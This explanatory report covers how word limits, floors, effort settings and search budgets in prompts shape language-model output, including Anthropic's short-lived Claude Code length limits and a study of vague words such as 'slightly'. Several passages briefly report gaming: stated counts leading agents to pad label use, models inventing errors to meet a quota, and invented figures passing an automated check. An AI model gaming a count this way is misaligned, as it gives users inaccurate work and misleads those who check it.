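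Anchoring explains why answers got longer under the 1,000-word cap, but not why Grok 4's answers got shorter under the 200-word cap, moving away from the number. It also fits poorly with the behavior of the customer service agents, which made hardly any extra calls when they could see a limit of 50. A model may well treat an essay's maximum length as a hint about how much to write, but a tool budget only as a ceiling.

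A pragmatic reading can fit all three results. A user who mentions 1,000 words probably wants a longer answer than one who mentions 200. But this reading could also fit almost any other result, because we don't know what length the model infers the user wants. Researchers could make the account easier to refute by asking people beforehand how long an answer they would expect under each cap, then checking whether the models' answers match those lengths.

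When a cap above the model's usual length makes answers longer, it is still hard to tell whether the cause is pragmatic reading, anchoring or training that rewarded closeness to the stated number. Three prompts could help to separate these explanations, all for tasks on which the model naturally writes about 800 words. The first would ask for at least 500 words, the second would add that the website rejects anything shorter, and the third would mention only that this is request number 500 today. If all three shortened the answers, anchoring would be the likely cause. If only the first did, the model was probably inferring what the user wanted. If the first two did but the third didn't, the cause could be satisficing, imitation or training. Repeating the test on a base model would show whether the effect was there before any reward training.

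## Limits in deployed systems and how to phrase requirements

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added two length limits to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's request) of its coding agent, Claude Code. Text between tool calls could be at most 25 words, and final responses at most 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed the limits four days later because they had contributed to worse coding.

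### The Claude Code limits

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the limits were meant to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy. The new model wrote more than its predecessor, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic tested the limits for several weeks, found no decline, and released them with the model. Later, while investigating complaints about Claude Code, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

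The complaints are poor evidence about the limits because other changes happened around the same time. Anthropic lowered the agent's default level of reasoning in early March, when the complaints began, and a bug introduced later that month repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning.

If an agent's success rate fell from 70 to 67 percent, an experiment would need about 3,800 independent runs with the limits, and as many without them, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Using the same tasks in both conditions would reduce this number, but a test with a few hundred runs could still easily miss the drop.

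Anthropic doesn't explain how the limits reduced performance. The agent may have been using the text between tool calls as working notes. That text stays in the conversation, so plans and findings written there can guide later steps, but 25 words leave little room for them. This limit also had no exception for difficult tasks, unlike the limit on final responses. Anthropic attributes the harm to the limits in combination with other prompt changes, so the same limits might do less damage in a different prompt.

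The case shows that a numerical limit can have unwanted effects, but it provides no evidence about bunching, because Anthropic published no message lengths. The messages might have clustered at 20 to 25 words or shrunk to ten. Even a cluster just under 25 words would have been ambiguous, since such a wordy model would probably have written more without the limit.

The limits addressed a habit of Opus 4.7, but they also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic now plans to evaluate every system prompt change on each model separately and to restrict model-specific instructions to the models that need them.

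### Developers' advice on length

Current guides from the large developers rarely specify length as a number. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* covers another model that tends to write long answers. In its sample instructions, responses should be "focused, brief, and concise", and reports and other files should be as long as the task needs, without filler. For progress updates, the guide specifies when to write instead of a word count. The agent should write one sentence before its first tool call, then a brief update only when it finds something important or changes direction.

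Advice that suits one model can be wrong for the next. Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates than its predecessor, so Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* tells developers to find and delete old instructions that discourage updates. Limiting text between tool calls to 25 words would probably make updates even rarer.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that "Be concise" can make answers too brief. It recommends listing what a short answer must keep, such as the conclusion, the evidence for it, any important caveat and the next action. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes a sample limit of 400 words, but the same prompt also describes the audience and ranks the contents by priority. The sample writing prompts in *Using GPT-6* contain no word limits. OpenAI also warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in project files, so a forgotten word limit in one of them might affect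 its answers.

Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends stating length constraints in the prompt, such as asking for a one-sentence summary. It also suggests including short sample answers to get concise ones. One of Google's own examples contains a counting error, where the user asks for five names for a flower shop and the response introduces a list of ten but gives five.

### Effort settings and search budgets

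Developers can also set a level of effort outside the prompt, usually from "low" to "max". These levels have largely replaced numerical budgets for a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject requests that set a thinking budget in tokens. Google Cloud describes similar named thinking levels for Gemini 3 and later models.

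Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* describes the effort setting as controlling how much work the model does on each turn, including thinking, tool calls and text for the user. Lowering effort on Opus 5 doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer. On Fable 5.1, low effort also makes the model search less, which the user may not want. OpenAI offers a separate verbosity setting with three levels. Both settings avoid giving the model a number to aim for, but they don't guarantee a particular length.

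For searches, OpenAI recommends what it calls a retrieval budget, although its sample for GPT-5.5 sets no maximum number of searches. The agent starts with one broad search and searches again only for a listed reason, such as a missing fact or a request for a complete list. After each result, it checks whether it can answer the main question with useful evidence. This is satisficing in Simon's sense, because the agent stops when its answer is good enough rather than after a set number of searches. If the method works, easy questions should take one search and hard ones several, with no cluster at any particular number. OpenAI doesn't publish search counts that would show whether this happens.

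For Opus 5, Anthropic suggests telling the agent to delegate only large, independent tasks to other agents, and it offers software settings that enforce limits on the number of agents running at once and the total cost.

An approaching limit can also make an agent stop too soon. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes starts wrapping up as it nears the maximum conversation length. If the software can condense the conversation and continue, Anthropic suggests explaining this in the prompt and telling the model not to stop early.

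Most of this advice comes without published evidence. OpenAI reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of internal coding evaluations and cut token use by 41 to 66 percent. But that comparison was of whole prompts, not numerical limits.

The most relevant result comes from Anthropic, which instructed Fable 5.1 to leave unrelated problems alone and, where a project keeps tests, to add "roughly one focused test per stated behavior". Anthropic reports that unrequested additions and saved test code fell substantially, with no measurable change in task success. Under this instruction, the number of tests depends on the content of the task, so a larger feature gets more of them. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the improvement came from the quoted phrase.

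### Vague words instead of numbers

If a model might treat numbers as targets, a user might prefer words such as "briefly" or "slightly". Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested ten such words, from "slightly" to "drastically", on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model divided working time among three tasks by entering percentages into a tool. One set of prompts told it that architects should spend, for example, "slightly more time on innovation". Each word appeared in 30 runs with the model's randomness set to zero. The whole study had 6,620 runs, including some with more randomness.

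| Word | Median share of time given to innovation |
|---|---|
| Slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| Moderately | 45% |
| Considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% to 65% |
| Drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The model distinguished weak words from strong ones, but finer differences in wording did not have reliable effects. For example, "moderately" produced a smaller share than "slightly", perhaps because the model interpreted it as advice to be moderate.

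In a second set of prompts, Tabach stated the current share of time, which affected the result far more than the choice of word did. When the current share was 0 or 5 percent, strong words produced shares about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones. When the current share was 75 percent, the median was 80 percent for all ten words. At 89 percent, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs. The weak words always led to a small increase, while several of the strong ones led to none.

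By contrast, when Tabach asked for exact percentages, the model entered them exactly. Exact numbers would help less with text length, because copying a percentage into a tool is much easier than writing exactly 500 words. The study also covers only one small model and doesn't test "briefly". Still, it suggests that a model could interpret "slightly longer" quite differently for a 300-word draft than for a 1,200-word one. A person would probably consider the starting length too, but Tabach didn't compare the model with people.

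Vague words don't necessarily prevent clustering. In the first set of prompts, all 120 runs with the four weakest words ended at exactly 50 percent, although the instruction didn't contain that number. Asking a model to answer "briefly" might likewise produce answers that cluster around its default length for a brief answer. The word is reasonable when the user wants a shorter answer and doesn't mind how much shorter, but it is a poor way to request a particular length.

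### Six versions of one request

Suppose a council wants a report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones, and a model would write about 800 words if the prompt gave no number. The table shows the predicted effect of six instructions.

| Instruction | Probable length | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 500 words | About 800, or less if the model treats the floor as a target | Very little on slack floors |
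| At most 1,200 words | Above 800, but usually below the last few words of the limit | Short essays with a slack cap |
| 600 to 1,000 words | About 800, with fewer very short or very long reports | Ranges with a binding upper limit |
| About 800 words, within 100 either way | Around 800, spread out by counting errors | Exact targets, but not this wording |
| At least 500 words, covering cost, reliability and charging | As long as the three topics require, or just above 500 if they require less | Lists of topics without a slack floor |
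| No number, but a note that councillors will read it before voting | Depends on the model and the subject | No measurements of this wording |

The effect of a minimum is the least certain. The best hint comes from the experiment by Kalibhat and colleagues, in which a low minimum apparently didn't stop one model from writing more.

The prediction for the cap is based on the essay experiment, where a slack cap lengthened every model's answers. But that cap was more than twice any model's average length without a cap. Here, 1,200 words is only one and a half times the natural length, so the increase would probably be smaller.

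The best evidence on the range comes from photo critiques that would have been far too long without a limit. In those, Gemma 4 31B wrote about four fifths of the upper number, which would be 800 words here. But the model would write about 800 words even without the range, so a count of 800 wouldn't show whether the range had any effect. The range might still be a sensible instruction, because it gives both the expected length and how much it can vary.

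The target is the clearest statement of what the user wants, and clustering around it would be a success. But if the user sends the same instruction for many subjects, a simple bus route and a complicated one would get reports of about the same length. The tolerance also has to suit the model. Qwen3-8B missed much shorter targets by so much that many of its reports would probably fall outside a margin of 100 words.

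Adding topics to the floor gives the model a reason to continue past 500 words. A list of aspects to cover lengthened most models' photo critiques. The floor matters only if the three topics take fewer than 500 words. If they take 400, the model has to add another 100, and the user may not need the floor.

If the instructions give no number, the model decides how long the answer should be. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a model that adjusts the length of its answers to how complex it judges the task to be, which is what most users want from a report. But some models naturally write longer answers than others, so changing models could more than double the length of an answer.

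The same choices apply to searches. A minimum number of searches can lead the agent to repeat queries, and a maximum can become the stopping point if the search never succeeds. A condition such as "stop when two independent sources confirm the price" gives the agent a reason to stop early, but the instruction still needs a maximum in case no second source exists.

### Practical rules

The following rules draw on these cases and the earlier experiments. The label after each rule shows whether an experiment has tested it or it is an inference.

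1. **State the intended amount separately from any hard limit (inferred).** For example, "Write about 800 words. The form rejects anything over 1,200." With a separate target, the model doesn't have to infer the desired length from the cap. No experiment has compared this wording with a cap alone.

2. **Give the reason for a floor (inferred).** Anthropic recommends explaining instructions in general. Its example replaces a bare ban on ellipses with the explanation that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. For a floor, the user could write that a website rejects posts under 500 words and that the post should otherwise be as long as the subject requires. This should help if the model bunches because it reads the floor as a hint about length.

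3. **Don't use a count as a substitute for quality (partly tested).** In the earlier experiments, required or stated counts led agents to pad their use of labels and models to invent errors. It is safer to describe what the number was supposed to achieve. Instead of "find at least ten bugs", Anthropic's advice for Opus 5 would be to ask for every bug and select the serious ones in a separate step. No experiment has measured how much padding this prevents.

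4. **Enforce hard limits in software (tested).** Models often exceed limits that appear only in the prompt. In the coding experiment, some runs far exceeded their stated token budget, and announcing an enforced budget had no clear benefit. The software limit needs some room above the intended amount, because it can cut off an answer in the middle of a sentence.

5. **Compare wordings on a sample of outputs (tested).** Small changes in wording altered how often models wrote the requested number of words, and the effects differed between models. The user should repeat the comparison after changing models, since even effort levels with the same name can produce different amounts of thinking.

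An example on OpenAI's help page about response length shows how the first and fourth rules can work together, and how they can fail. The prompt asks for a summary of about 80 words, and a software setting stops the output at 120 tokens. Google estimates that 100 tokens are roughly 60 to 80 words, so 120 tokens would hold about 72 to 96 words. Token counts vary between models, but this limit could cut off an acceptable summary. Some models' reasoning also counts towards the limit, so Anthropic advises developers to leave room for it.

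OpenAI has no equivalent setting for a minimum, so a program has to count the words afterwards and ask for a revision if the text is too short. That request is more useful if it names the missing content, such as "the section on charging doesn't give a cost", because the model could satisfy "You are 40 words short" by adding any 40 words.

For the fifth rule, a fairly small sample is enough if the user only wants to see how a wording changes length. Suppose 50 tasks each run once with the number and once without it, and the difference in length has a standard deviation of 200 words. The standard error of the average difference is then 200 / √50, or about 28 words, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 80 words. But 50 tasks are too few to detect a loss of quality as small as the one in Claude Code, so the user should also read some of the outputs, especially those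 near the threshold, and not rely on an average score alone.

### Requirements that a program must check

A numerical limit is easier to check than a stated purpose. A program can count the words in a report, and everyone who counts them in the same way will get the same result. Checking whether the report is useful requires a person or another model, and models that grade answers may favour longer ones. Some uses also need a numerical limit, since journals reject abstracts that are too long and companies need to know what an agent could cost.

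This is a good reason to keep numbers, but the number doesn't always have to be in the prompt. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 reports would fall below a 500-word minimum if the prompt didn't mention it. A program could find those 20 and ask for revisions, which would add about 2 percent more runs, and the other 980 would keep their natural length. If 550 of the 1,000 would fall short, as in the earlier invented example, leaving out the minimum would waste more than half of the first attempts, and reports on simple subjects might fail repeatedly. It therefore makes sense to state a threshold in the prompt when most outputs would otherwise miss it, and to leave it to the software when few would. This rule is also an inference, and it assumes that the user has measured the natural length.

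The program can also count something closer to what the user needs. For the bus report, it could check that each of five bus models has a purchase price and a source. Extra sentences wouldn't help the report pass this check, but an invented price would. Someone therefore still has to compare a few of the prices with their sources.
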